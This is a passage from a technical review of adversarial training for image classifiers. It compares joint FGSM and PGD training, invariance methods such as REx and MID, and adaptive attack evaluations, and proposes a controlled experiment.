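How well a discriminator can tell attacks apart depends on the traces they leave. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* measured these traces on a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, which is closer to joint adversarial training than the undefended networks in earlier attribution studies. A vision transformer given only the perturbations of airplane images identified the correct one of nine attacks 45.1% of the time, against 11% for guessing. It could barely separate PGD from DeepFool at the same perturbation limit of 8/255, and a second classifier for just those two attacks gave the correct one an average probability of 63%. Traces therefore survive adversarial training but are faint for similar attacks, though FGSM was not among the nine attacks tested.

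### ARN against attackers who know about it

HGD, an earlier denoiser, is the natural comparison for ARN. Zhou and colleagues trained it on the same two PGD attacks, but it has no loss term for hiding which attack was used. These are error rates on CIFAR-10, so lower is better.

| Attack | PGD training | HGD | ARN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.86% | 10.41% | 8.21% |
| Untargeted PGD, seen by all three | 51.02% | 39.44% | 38.66% |
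| AutoAttack | 53.66% | 42.34% | 38.94% |
| JSMA, which alters a few pixels a lot | 44.59% | 38.65% | 35.49% |
| Spatial transformation, which warps the image | 44.86% | 42.89% | 36.81% |
| Wasserstein attack, which moves brightness between pixels | 40.32% | 37.67% | 24.17% |

ARN beats HGD by less than a point on the attack both trained on and by more than 13 points on the Wasserstein attack. This is roughly what one would expect if ARN had learned something that carries over to other attacks. In Zhou and colleagues' ablation chart, removing L_att lowered accuracy under AutoAttack, larger PGD perturbations and the spatial attack, while removing the Gaussian term lowered it mainly under the spatial attack.

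But in these tests, the attacker doesn't know that ARN is there. Zhou and colleagues tested adaptive attacks separately. On MNIST at a limit of 0.3, ARN's error under targeted PGD rose from 1.29% in the ordinary test to 58.52% when the attacker ran targeted PGD through ARN and the classifier together. A PGD-trained network without any cleaning had an error of 8.38% under targeted PGD.

The CIFAR-10 test used a shortcut known as BPDA. The attacker cleans the image with ARN, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and applies that gradient to the original, as though the cleaning step did not change the gradient. ARN's error under this attack was 60.47%, compared with 51.02% for the PGD-trained network under ordinary PGD. ARN's true error may well be higher, because BPDA was the weaker attack on MNIST, where it produced an error of 24.65% and the full gradient produced 58.52%.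 An attacker with a copy of ARN could use the full gradient.

Training on more varied attacks also helped considerably. When Zhou and colleagues trained ARN for MNIST on PGD and the untargeted spatial attack, error under the still unseen Wasserstein attack fell from 25.79% to 16.32%, and error under the targeted spatial attack fell from 13.73% to 7.94%. Error under untargeted PGD rose only from 1.85% to 3.66%. They suggest that one strong attack such as PGD may be enough if the unseen attacks are all similar, and that otherwise the training attacks should roughly cover those the defender expects. Covering expected attacks is a sensible goal, but a more modest one than learning features that hold up against any attack.

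Other work borrows from domain adaptation, which fits a model to a new kind of data using some samples of it. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* describes two examples, a 2018 method by Song and colleagues and adversarial feature desensitization, which Bashivan and colleagues published in 2021. According to that paper, both treat clean images as one domain and PGD examples as the other. They therefore encourage features that are alike on clean and attacked images, but they don't compare attacks with each other.

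### Equalising the losses

*Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* treats each attack as a domain and applies risk extrapolation, or REx, a method for making a model work equally well on several kinds of data. If Lₖ is the average loss under attack k, the training loss becomes

$$L_{\text{REx}}=\bar L+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_k(L_k)$$

where the first term is the ordinary average over attacks and the second is the variance of the Lₖ. The procedure has four steps.

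1. The trainer runs ordinary averaged training until accuracy on the training attacks levels off or peaks.
2. The trainer resets the optimiser and switches on the variance penalty, usually with β = 10.
3. For each batch, the trainer runs every attack on every image, computes one average loss per attack, and updates the weights on the combined loss.
4. Training stops when worst-case accuracy over the training attacks peaks on validation images.

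The REx penalty depends only on the losses. The two-rule network has a loss of 0.127 under both attacks, so its variance is zero and REx cannot distinguish it from the network with one shared feature. REx encourages equal performance across attacks, which a network can achieve without invariant features.

What the penalty does in practice is change how much each attack counts. Differentiating the loss gives the weight of attack k in the update:

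$$w_k=\frac1K\big[1+2\beta(L_k-\bar L)\big]$$

With β = 10, an attack whose loss is 0.05 below the average has a weight of zero. If its loss is lower still, the weight is negative, and the update increases the loss on that attack's examples.

Let g be the amount by which the PGD loss exceeds the FGSM loss. The weights are then ½(1 + βg) for PGD and ½(1 − βg) for FGSM. At β = 10 and g = 0.1, the weights are 1 and 0, so the network trains only on PGD examples. With a wider gap at the same β, the FGSM weight becomes negative, and training pushes the network to do worse on FGSM examples.

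That might still help protect against catastrophic overfitting. In the earlier example, the collapsed network had losses of 0.1 under FGSM and 5.0 under PGD, and the sound one had losses of 1.2 and 1.5. The penalty adds about 60 to the collapsed network's loss and only 0.2 to the sound one's. These penalties are calculated rather than measured, since the paper's REx experiments did not include training on FGSM examples.

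The main REx model trained on clean images, l-infinity PGD, l-infinity DeepFool and the l2 Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no fixed limit on the size of the change. A second group used clean images and PGD in l1, l2 and l-infinity. The attacks held out from all training were AutoAttack and harder settings of PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. On CIFAR-10, for example, the harder PGD took 70 steps with a limit of 12/255, and DeepFool's limit rose from 0.011 to 8/255.

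Worst-case accuracy rose from 3.4% to 25.9% on MNIST and from 16.9% to 23.5% on CIFAR-10. Each figure excludes one attack tuned so strongly that every model failed. Much of the MNIST gain comes from DeepFool at a limit of 0.4, where the averaged network scored 7.1% and the REx network 64.8%. Clean accuracy on MNIST fell from 99.0% to 90.0%, as one would expect from the negative weights.

The CIFAR-10 results are more informative about joint training. This table gives accuracies for models that all had tuned learning-rate schedules. Training for the last column starts with the single attack that combines l1, l2 and l-infinity PGD, then applies REx to the three attacks separately.

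| Test | PGD only | Average | Average + REx | Combined PGD + REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 80.8% | 80.0% | 76.8% | 77.4% |
| l-infinity PGD, 8/255 | 47.3% | 34.4% | 48.1% | 48.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner, standard setting | 17.4% | 14.5% | 29.6% | 20.9% |
| AutoAttack, l-infinity, 8/255 | 44.8% | 33.5% | 43.1% | 44.8% |
| Worst case, attacks new to every model | 28.9% | 16.9% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
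| Worst case, all attacks | 16.9% | 14.2% | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| Recolouring attack | 50.5% | 24.5% | 63.5% | 58.2% |
| Spatial transformation | 12.1% | 4.0% | 31.8% | 22.7% |

Plain averaging over several attacks was worse than PGD-only training in every row. It scored 12 points lower than PGD-only training on the attacks new to every model. REx recovered 11 of those points, which left the averaged network about level with PGD-only training. Only the combined version did better than PGD-only training, by 1.4 points.

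The headline gain on CIFAR-10 also comes partly from Carlini-Wagner, an attack that the REx model had trained on and the PGD-only model had not. The 16.9% is the result for the PGD-only model, which was weakest against that attack.

The recolouring and spatial results are harder to dismiss. No model trained on similar attacks, and the averaged network did badly on both despite having the same training attacks as REx, so the variance penalty made the difference. It is less clear that the penalty worked by producing invariant features, because it also gives more weight to whichever attack has the highest loss, which was probably Carlini-Wagner. A useful control would leave out the variance term and give Carlini-Wagner a fixed, heavier weight from the start. If that network did as well as REx on the spatial attack, the extra weight on Carlini-Wagner examples would explain the improvement.

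REx greatly improved the averaged network's accuracy on corrupted images, but PGD-only training still did better. On CIFAR-10-C, which contains images with blur, noise, fog and similar corruptions, mean accuracy was 52.3% for PGD-only training, 26.5% for the averaged network and 48.2% for the averaged network with REx. The order was the same under AutoAttack at a larger limit of 12/255, with accuracies of 25.9%, 15.6% and 24.2%, respectively.

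In the paper's preliminary runs, both the averaged and the REx networks lost a lot of robustness when each image received one randomly chosen attack instead of every attack. This counts against choosing attacks at random in joint training, even though doing so would save compute. REx also did not help a network previously trained only on l-infinity PGD.

The paper includes no attack designed specifically against REx. This matters less than it would for ARN, because REx produces an ordinary network with no added component in front of it, so gradient attacks work on it directly. There is also little sign of gradient masking, since AutoAttack includes a search that uses no gradients, and the accuracy of all the MNIST networks fell close to zero under PGD at 0.4.

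### Rehearsing an unknown attack

Zhang and colleagues' Meta Invariance Defense (MID) holds back one training attack in each round to simulate an unknown attack. Its pool contains four attacks, the targeted and untargeted versions of PGD and MIM. MIM is an iterative gradient attack with momentum and is closely related to PGD, so the held-out attack is fairly similar to the others.

MID also has a teacher network that trains on clean images and then stays fixed. The teacher has an encoder, a classifier and a decoder. The student is a new encoder that has to work with the teacher's classifier.

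1. The trainer picks three of the four attacks at random, runs them on the batch, and computes the student's loss.
2. The trainer takes one gradient step on that loss, which gives a temporary student.
3. The trainer runs the fourth attack and computes the temporary student's loss on it.
4. The trainer adds the two losses and updates the real student to reduce the sum.

Each of the two losses has three terms. The first is the ordinary classification error. The second compares the student's features on the attacked image with the teacher's features on the clean one. The third uses an image that the teacher's decoder reconstructs from the student's features, and penalizes differences between the features that the teacher's encoder extracts from this image and from the clean one.

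Holding an attack back makes a difference because of how the temporary step works. Let J′ be the loss on the three attacks, J″ the loss on the fourth, and α the size of the step. To a first approximation, the loss of the temporary student on the fourth attack is

$$J''\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla J'(\theta)\big)\approx J''(\theta)-\alpha\,\nabla J''(\theta)\cdot\nabla J'(\theta)$$

The last term rewards weights for which an improvement on the three attacks is also an improvement on the fourth.

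Suppose training updates the weights on the two features in the two-rule network, which both start at 1. A step on FGSM examples changes only the weight of the feature that is active there, so the loss on PGD examples stays at 0.127. In the network with one shared feature, the gradient of the loss is −0.238 under both attacks, so a step of size 1 on FGSM examples raises the weight to 1.238 and lowers the PGD loss to 0.081. Unlike REx, this procedure favours the shared feature. MID updates an encoder rather than the final weights, but the same reasoning applies to separate pathways inside the encoder.

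The ablation compares plain training on the pool with versions that add each part of MID. It measures accuracy under AutoAttack, which was not in the pool.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD only | 50.88% | 18.50% |
| Whole pool, no invariance term | 50.24% | 21.40% |
| With one attack held back | 52.43% | 23.00% |
| With the teacher as well | 52.04% | 23.69% |
| Full MID | 53.29% | 28.43% |

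On CIFAR-10, training on four attacks without an invariance term did no better than training on PGD. Holding one attack back added about two points, and the comparisons with the teacher added a little more. On CIFAR-100, training on four attacks helped by itself, and the comparisons with the teacher accounted for most of the remaining gain.

There are good reasons to doubt the absolute numbers, however. MID correctly classified 64.48% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 69.88% of images perturbed by untargeted PGD. Higher accuracy under attack than on clean images is a sign that the attack failed. Accuracy under FGSM was 41.63%, so FGSM's single step did far more damage than PGD's many steps of the same kind.

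Zhang and colleagues say in one place that they generated the test attacks on the teacher and kept them fixed, and in another that they attacked the target model directly. Their results, including those for their PGD-trained baseline, fit the first description better. The baseline scored 57.70% under "white-box" PGD but only 13.88% on examples transferred from a substitute network. An attacker with full access could have used those transferred examples too, so the baseline's real white-box accuracy can't have been above 13.88%.

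MID's scores under the spatial attack on CIFAR-10 also disagree, with 50.41% in one table and 64.61% in another. None of the attacks tested appears to have been designed for this defence. The ablation may still show which parts of MID help against a fixed set of attacked images, but those results may not hold against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

One of the extra experiments adds FGSM to the pool, which is the closest any of these papers comes to testing whether FGSM improves training that already includes PGD. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 53.29% to 53.88% under AutoAttack, from 54.71% to 58.58% under DDN, and from 55.37% to 59.40% under FAB. Clean accuracy fell from 64.48% to 60.71%. Taken at face value, these results favour adding FGSM in combination with MID's other terms, but its effect without those terms is unknown. The doubts about the test attacks also apply here.

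Another experiment removes the targeted attacks from the pool and leaves untargeted PGD and MIM. Accuracy under targeted PGD then falls from 66.47% to 25.01% on CIFAR-10 but hardly changes on MNIST. Targeted PGD uses the same steps as untargeted PGD with a different goal, so it is about as close to untargeted PGD as an unseen attack can be. If MID had learned features that no attack of this family could disturb, removing the targeted attacks should not have lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy so much.

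Zhang and colleagues also tried to identify the invariant features. They split CIFAR-10 images into coarse patterns and fine detail by filtering out high or low spatial frequencies. Given only the coarsest patterns, an undefended network was about as accurate on attacked images as on clean ones. As they added finer detail, its accuracy on attacked images fell sharply. They concluded that the invariant features lie mostly in the coarse patterns, and images redrawn from MID's features look like slightly blurred originals. But the attacks in this test targeted networks that use fine detail. An attacker facing a network that relies on coarse patterns would presumably alter those.

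MID takes about 2,530 seconds for one pass through CIFAR-10, compared with 590 for ordinary PGD training and 2,300 for plain training on the pool. A fair baseline would therefore use over four times the computation of ordinary PGD training. Zhang and colleagues tried PGD training on a larger network, WRN-34-10, which averaged 55.95% over their tests, compared with 59.25% for MID.

### When invariance and classification conflict

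Even a well-chosen invariance term can conflict with the classification loss. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024) examines a simple version that adds the classification losses on a clean image and its PGD example to a penalty on the distance between their features. The researchers found that for over 40% of the network's parameters, the gradient of the penalty pointed against the gradient of the classification loss.

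Their explanation is that penalizing the distance between clean and attacked features changes both. Suppose a feature is 1 on a clean image, where it indicates the right class, and −1 on the attacked version. A penalty on the squared difference pulls both values towards 0, where the feature doesn't indicate any class. Classification therefore improves on the attacked image but gets worse on the clean one.

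The remedy is to hold the clean end still. With z for the features of the clean image and z′ for those of the attacked one, the loss becomes

$$\alpha\,\ell(x',y)+\beta\,\ell(x,y)+\gamma\,\mathrm{Dist}\big(h(z'),\,\mathrm{sg}(z)\big)$$

where sg is a stop-gradient. It tells the optimiser to treat z as a constant, so the penalty can only move the attacked features towards the clean ones. The function h is a small extra network that predicts the clean features from the attacked ones, which Waseda and colleagues expect to make training steadier.

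Waseda and colleagues identified a second problem in batch normalisation. Clean and attacked images have different batch statistics, and mixed statistics suit neither. They therefore use separate normalisation layers for the two kinds of input during training. After training, the network uses the layers for attacked images on every input, so it doesn't need to detect attacks.

A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 shows the effect of each change before h is added. Gradient agreement is the cosine between the gradient of the penalty and the gradient of the classification loss.

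| Version | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Gradient agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple penalty | 82.93% | 46.50% | 0.06 |
| Stop-gradient only | 82.47% | 45.21% | 0.68 |
| Separate normalisation only | 84.35% | 47.96% | 0.14 |
| Both | 85.51% | 49.30% | 0.59 |

The stop-gradient resolves most of the conflict but doesn't improve accuracy by itself here. The version with the best gradient agreement has the lowest accuracy in both columns. Separate normalisation is more reliable, and raised accuracy under AutoAttack on both datasets and both architectures tested. On a larger network, WRN-34-10, it accounted for most of a rise from 41.17% to 47.98%.

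This method trains on PGD alone and compares attacked images with clean ones, so it doesn't test invariance between attacks. But the same problem could easily arise when enforcing that invariance. A penalty on the distance between FGSM and PGD features could pull the less damaged set towards the more damaged one, because it doesn't specify which set should change. Comparing both with fixed clean features avoids this. MID already does so because its teacher never changes, and Waseda and colleagues suggest that defences with a separate teacher succeed largely because they avoid the two problems. If they are right, part of MID's gain may come from having a stable target, which a developer could also provide when training on PGD alone.

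## Tests against other attacks within the same limit

The most direct test of joint training would be to train one network on FGSM and PGD examples and another on PGD examples alone, then attack both at the same perturbation limit with an algorithm not used to train either. Few published experiments resemble this. In the closest one, on deepfake detectors, training on PGD alone gave slightly better results.

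### Deepfake detectors

A deepfake detector classifies a picture of a face as genuine or manipulated. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) trained five detectors on FaceForensics++, a collection of real and altered face videos. Every adversarial training set was 80% clean images and 20% adversarial ones. When training used two attacks, each supplied half of the adversarial images, so adding a second attack increased their variety but not their number.

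The attacks were FGSM, PGD with four steps of 4/255, and FPBA, which combines changes to pixels with changes to an image's frequency content. All three had an l-infinity limit of 9/255. For a detector trained on FGSM and PGD, FPBA is therefore a new attack algorithm within the same perturbation set.

The table gives the share of attacked images that fooled the detectors, averaged over all five, so lower is better.

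| Attack left out of training | Training on both other attacks | Training on one of them |
|---|---|---|
| FPBA | FGSM and PGD: 35.7% | PGD: 29.5%, FGSM: 43.4% |
| FGSM | PGD and FPBA: 29.7% | PGD: 31.1%, FPBA: 32.1% |
| PGD | FGSM and FPBA: 29.7% | FGSM: 50.6%, FPBA: 52.3% |

FPBA fooled the jointly trained detectors more often than those trained on PGD alone. The joint result is close to 36.5%, the midpoint of the two single-attack results, as if replacing half of the PGD examples with FGSM examples had only diluted the PGD training.

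Training on FGSM and FPBA together protected far better against PGD than training on either alone, so combining attacks can help against an unseen one. Serrano and colleagues conclude that variety in training improves generalisation. Their results support this for FGSM with FPBA, but not for FGSM with PGD, two attacks that are much more alike.

The six-point advantage of PGD-only training may depend heavily on one detector. FPBA fooled the PGD-trained version of Xception, a standard image network, 10.9% of the time, compared with 28.7% to 37.9% for the other four detectors. Without Xception, the PGD-only average would be 34.2%. The paper doesn't break down the joint result by detector, so the two training methods can't be compared on the remaining four.

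All the test examples also came from undefended detectors, so the case Serrano and colleagues call white-box is only a transfer attack from an undefended detector of the same design.

The detectors seem to have learned attack-specific traces. After they were trained on PGD examples alone, PGD fooled them 0.1% of the time and FGSM 31.1%, although FGSM was the weaker attack on undefended detectors (71.7% against 99.6% for PGD). A detector that was robust over the whole perturbation set would have withstood both attacks. These detectors had apparently learned to recognise the kind of PGD example generated against an undefended detector of the same design.

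Joint training also did badly on faces from another dataset, Celeb-DF-V2. FPBA examples made on a detector of the same design fooled the jointly trained detectors 64.1% of the time and the undefended ones 45.5%. Both the attack and the kind of deepfake were new to the detectors, so the result can't be attributed to FGSM and PGD training alone, but that training hadn't produced features that stayed stable when both changed.

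### Mixed attacks on ordinary photographs

*Improving model robustness through hybrid adversarial training* combines FGSM and PGD in training. It reports that the training loss fell steadily, the test loss stayed stable, and its two training strategies differed little in defensive performance. The study attributes the small difference to its relatively simple model and dataset. Another possible explanation is that FGSM and PGD examples were too similar for the choice of strategy to matter. The loss curves don't show which explanation is right, because a network can fit its training attacks well and still fail against another attack.

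Khamaiseh and colleagues report more informative numbers for their Various Attacks framework, although its final pool of attacks probably excludes FGSM. They compared the framework with PGD-only training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using a limit of 8/255 in the tests. The framework's own networks were WideResNet-34s. Robust accuracies were as follows.

| Test | CIFAR-10, PGD only | CIFAR-10, Various Attacks | CIFAR-100, PGD only | CIFAR-100, Various Attacks |
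|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 86.89% | 91.15% | 60.73% | 61.90% |
| FGSM | 57.78% | 64.98% | 31.08% | 32.77% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 51.68% | 68.71% | 27.79% | 29.92% |
| MIM | 51.09% | 61.69% | 27.47% | 29.55% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 49.90% | 56.52% | 26.13% | 28.13% |
| AutoAttack | 48.32% | 55.74% | 24.90% | 25.93% |

AutoAttack is the best test of generalisation here, because MIM and Carlini-Wagner were probably among the training attacks. The framework gained 7.4 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 but only 1.0 on CIFAR-100. It also changed the order of the attacks, their pairing with image classes and the learning-rate schedule, so the gain can't be attributed solely to the variety of attacks. Khamaiseh and colleagues don't say whether the two methods used the same amount of computation.

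Their ablation is more relevant to joint training. In it, FGSM lowered clean and robust accuracy, while MIM and Carlini-Wagner raised both. But the FGSM result comes from a single pair of CIFAR-100 networks, which they tested only on clean images, FGSM and PGD.

The framework's PGD score on CIFAR-10 also looks suspiciously high. Accuracy was 68.71% under twenty steps of PGD and 64.98% under a single FGSM step, although PGD should normally lower accuracy more at the same limit. The PGD score is also 13 points above the AutoAttack score, while the gap for PGD-only training is 3.4 points. Something about the network seems to have made PGD less effective.

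Running PGD for longer did not reveal the problem, since accuracy was still 68.58% after 40 steps. Croce and Hein similarly found that PGD with a fixed step size soon stopped improving, while APGD kept finding higher losses. If accuracy stops falling as steps are added, that may therefore show only that this version of PGD is stuck.

### How a weak attack can reverse a ranking

Robust accuracy under any one attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, so a defence can raise its score either by becoming more robust or by making it harder for that attack to find adversarial examples that still exist.

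The CIFAR-10 comparison by Khamaiseh and colleagues includes some large discrepancies. GAIRAT gives more weight to training images that are easy to attack, and Customized AT adapts training to individual images. Curriculum AT is the method of Cai and colleagues described earlier.

| Training | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD only | 57.78% | 51.68% | 48.32% |
| GAIRAT | 56.69% | 58.63% | 42.48% |
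| Customized AT | 81.29% | 68.47% | 21.68% |
| Curriculum AT | 78.55% | 40.27% | 0.14% |

A developer who tested only with PGD would choose GAIRAT over PGD-only training by seven points. Under AutoAttack, GAIRAT is six points worse.

Curriculum AT is the most relevant of these because its training includes both FGSM and PGD examples. It had the second-highest FGSM score in the table but almost no accuracy under AutoAttack. MIM, a close relative of PGD, reduced its accuracy to 3.83%. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was higher under FGSM (70.55%) than on clean images (64.73%), which is a warning sign of label leaking or a curved loss surface. Khamaiseh and colleagues do not say whether their version kept FGSM examples in later batches, so this isn't a definitive test of joint training. But training on both kinds of example at some point evidently doesn't guarantee robustness to another algorithm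 within the same limit.

PGD accuracy can overstate the robustness of a model trained with a one-step attack, even when training hasn't completely collapsed. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that its improved version of FGSM training at 8/255 reaches 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack. This gap of nearly nine points is larger than most gains claimed for new methods in this field.

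Defences trained on PGD can have the same problem. The method in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (2023) treats adversarial examples as separate classes during training. It kept 54.25% accuracy under PGD with 1,000 steps but did worse under AutoAttack, which the paper attributes to using PGD to make the adversarial classes. In the paper's tests on unforeseen attacks, the defence also did better against PGD in other norms than against Carlini-Wagner. A defence's accuracy can therefore depend on the attack algorithm as well as the perturbation limit.

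Weak tests don't always change the conclusion. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested a range of image classifiers with FGSM and PGD, then repeated part of the comparison with AutoAttack and reached nearly all the same conclusions. Two training set-ups appeared to improve robustness only under FGSM and PGD, but those differences were not statistically significant. FGSM and PGD can be adequate for comparing ordinary networks. The risk of a wrong conclusion is greatest when a training method gives the network a way to defeat those two attacks in particular, as joint training might.

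### Defences that failed against adaptive attacks

Researchers learned to distrust such scores after several rounds of broken defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on some form of gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, under the conditions originally specified for each defence. Plain PGD training was not among the defences they broke.

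In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen more defences. Most of the papers proposing these defences had already included an attack described as adaptive. Often, the attack didn't target the part of the defence that mattered, or the attacker gave up too easily when it failed.

AutoAttack is a good minimum test but not always a sufficient one, because it runs the same attacks on every defence, while an adaptive attacker studies how a particular defence works. *MixedNUTS* (2024) notes that FGSM and PGD can fail even on networks that aren't robust. It uses AutoAttack as its main test and strengthens it to suit its own defence, which is a sensible approach for others too.

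LAFEAT (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021) is especially relevant to claims about stable features because it uses a network's internal features to attack it. The attacker leaves the defended network unchanged.

1. The attacker trains small classifiers to predict the label from the features at several layers inside the network.
2. For a given image, the attacker computes the loss of the network's own answer and the losses of these small classifiers.
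3. The attacker follows the gradient of a weighted combination of the losses, keeping the change within the usual limit.
4. The attack succeeds only if the network's final answer is wrong.

A simplified form of the attacker's loss is

$$L_{\text{attack}}(x')=L_{\text{final}}(x')+\sum_k\lambda_k L_k(x')$$

where x′ is the attacked image, Lₖ is the loss of the small classifier at layer k, and λₖ is its weight. If the later layers give a misleading gradient, the earlier ones may still provide a useful direction. Yu and colleagues found that the internal features of some supposedly robust networks were easy to attack, and that using them could make an attack stronger than one based on the final output alone.

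If joint training produces features that withstand unseen attacks, LAFEAT should gain little from using them. But if LAFEAT fails, that is evidence only about the layers, weights and search the attacker chose.

### Occupancy sensors and network traffic

Some applied studies repeat the argument for invariant features without testing many unseen attacks. Chaudhari, Xiao and Sun (2026), in *ADS Guard*, studied networks that use readings such as temperature and carbon dioxide to detect whether a room is occupied. ADS-Guard cleans the readings before they reach the classifier. It trains on clean readings and FGSM examples and penalizes the distance between their internal features. This penalty is an explicit invariance term, which plain joint training lacks.

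Chaudhari and colleagues tested ADS-Guard against FGSM and PGD, then against adaptive versions of both that follow gradients through the cleaning step as well as the classifier. They did not use AutoAttack. PGD was not used in training ADS-Guard, so it is an unseen attack algorithm, though a closely related one. The averages below are for PGD and cover five classifiers on each of three datasets.

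| Dataset | No defence | ADS-Guard, ordinary PGD | ADS-Guard, adaptive PGD | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Occupancy | 75.4% | 87.4% | 84.3% | 94.7% |
| Room Occupancy | 88.2% | 95.3% | 88.6% | 95.8% |
| Building59 | 34.5% | 50.0% | 36.1% | 49.6% |

When the attacker used adaptive PGD, which takes ADS-Guard into account, the defence lost nearly all of its benefit on two of the three datasets. On Building59, which has three levels of occupancy, ADS-Guard raised average accuracy by 15.5 points under ordinary PGD but by only 1.6 under adaptive PGD. One of the five classifiers, a recurrent network (GRU), scored lower with ADS-Guard under adaptive PGD (34.12%) than without a defence under ordinary PGD (39.42%).

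Chaudhari and colleagues describe ADS-Guard as about as robust as PGD training, but that comparison uses scores from the attack that ignores ADS-Guard. Under adaptive attack, PGD training scores about 7 to 14 points higher on average. ADS-Guard still has a practical advantage because one copy can protect several classifiers without retraining them.

In *Residual-guided hybrid framework for adversarially robust deep learning-based network intrusion detection*, Saha, Pervaiz and colleagues (2026) trained the classifier in their system for detecting malicious network traffic on clean examples and 10-step PGD examples. Its accuracy was 97.88% on clean data, 84.92% under FGSM and 81.75% under PGD. FGSM was the only attack in the robustness test that the classifier had not trained on. Because FGSM is a weaker search of a set that PGD training already covers, the result provides almost no evidence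 about unseen attacks.

The comparison with other models is also hard to interpret. It includes a random forest with 61.85% accuracy under PGD. An ordinary random forest is a collection of decision trees and has no gradient for PGD to follow, so the adversarial examples used to test it presumably came from another model. The ablation reports no accuracy under attack, so it can't show how much of the robustness came from adversarial training.

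The system also rejects inputs that a separate autoencoder reconstructs poorly. An attacker who knows this could look for a change that fools the classifier but leaves the input easy to reconstruct. Saha and colleagues raise this possibility and leave it for future work, along with AutoAttack-style tests. Their argument that the system should also resist unseen perturbations is therefore still a prediction.

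### A reference point for AutoAttack scores

The measured advantage of Various Attacks depends on the baseline as much as on the attack. TRADES is a common variant of PGD training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. It scored 52.02% under AutoAttack in the CIFAR-10 tests of Khamaiseh and colleagues. LAS-AT, which learns how to set the attack during training, scored 53.03%. Various Attacks beat plain PGD training by 7.4 points, but beat the best of the other methods in the comparison by only 2.7.

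Adversarial training can reach much higher scores without adding FGSM. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached about 74% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with adversarial training in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They used far larger networks and a great deal of synthetic training data, so their score isn't a fair baseline for a WideResNet-34 trained on the original images. But it shows how much network size and data can matter, so both must be equal in any comparison that credits joint training with a gain of a few points.

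### An experiment that could settle the question

A fair experiment would give every recipe the same network, data, perturbation limit and amount of computation. CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255 would be a natural place to start. Three recipes require the same amount of computation, according to the earlier count of forward-backward passes.

| Recipe | PGD steps | Examples in each update | Passes per image |
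|---|---|---|---|
| PGD only | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| FGSM and PGD | 10, plus one FGSM step | 2 | 13 |
| Early and final points of one PGD run | 11 | 2 | 13 |

The third recipe is the control described earlier for the benefit of a second, weaker example.

The weight on the FGSM loss should also vary, for instance 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, with the same weights for the early PGD point in the control. Five random seeds for each of the seven resulting settings make 35 training runs. The learning rate for each recipe should be tuned with equal effort, and the report should include the runs that collapse.

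The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the effect. FGSM-type and PGD training are often only a few points apart, so adding FGSM to PGD will probably make an even smaller difference. *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training* (2022) reports CIFAR-100 accuracies under APGD with the cross-entropy loss of 28.90% (spread 0.20 points) for PGD training and 25.54% (spread 0.245 points) for "fast" adversarial training. Under targeted APGD, the gap was 2.5 points.

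If separately trained networks vary by about 0.25 points, the difference between two averages of five has a standard error of

$$0.25\times\sqrt{2/5}\approx 0.16\ \text{points}$$

The choice of test images adds more uncertainty. If exactly one of the two networks is right on 10% of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is roughly √(0.10/10,000), or 0.32 points. Combined with the earlier uncertainty, the standard error is about 0.36 points. A one-point advantage for joint training would be fairly convincing, but a 0.3-point advantage would not.

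The evaluation should then test every network with AutoAttack and an attack designed for joint training. The designed attack could use LAFEAT-style losses on the internal features, many random starts, and a range of step sizes. It could also start from corners of the perturbation set far from both the FGSM and the PGD example, since training has already lowered the loss at those two points. An image should count as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack, including examples transferred from the other networks in the experiment. If transferred examples cause more errors than direct attacks, the direct attacks are probably failing because of gradient masking.

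The experimenter could also test whether each network had learned attack-invariant features, which accuracy alone would not show. This would involve freezing the network and training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from its internal features whether an image came from FGSM or PGD. The probe would always be right on the two-rule network described earlier, but would do no better than chance, or 50%, on the network with one shared feature.

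The probe needs two controls. PGD usually fools a network more often than FGSM does, so the probe might identify the attack from signs that the network will misclassify the image. Using only images that the network classifies correctly under both attacks would reduce this problem. The second control is a probe trained to identify the attack from the perturbation itself. If it can't, the two attacks are producing nearly the same examples, and a failure to tell them apart from the features is only weak evidence that the features are attack-invariant.

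The PGD-only network should get the same probes, because its features may already contain as little information about which attack was used. The case for attack-invariant features would be strongest if joint training lowered the probe's accuracy relative to PGD-only training and also improved worst-case accuracy under the unseen attacks. If worst-case accuracy improved but the probe worked equally well on both networks, joint training would be useful for some other reason. If the probe did worse but worst-case accuracy stayed the same, joint training would have made FGSM and PGD examples harder to distinguish by their features without making the network more robust to the unseen attacks.

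## Tests against other kinds of perturbation

Experiments that train on FGSM and PGD together and then test against other norms, rotations or simulated weather are hard to find. The best available guide is work on PGD-only training in l-infinity, because adding FGSM at the same limit adds no new kind of perturbation. In that work, networks usually become somewhat more robust to perturbations absent from training, but they gain almost nothing against a few kinds.

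### Transfer from one kind of change to another

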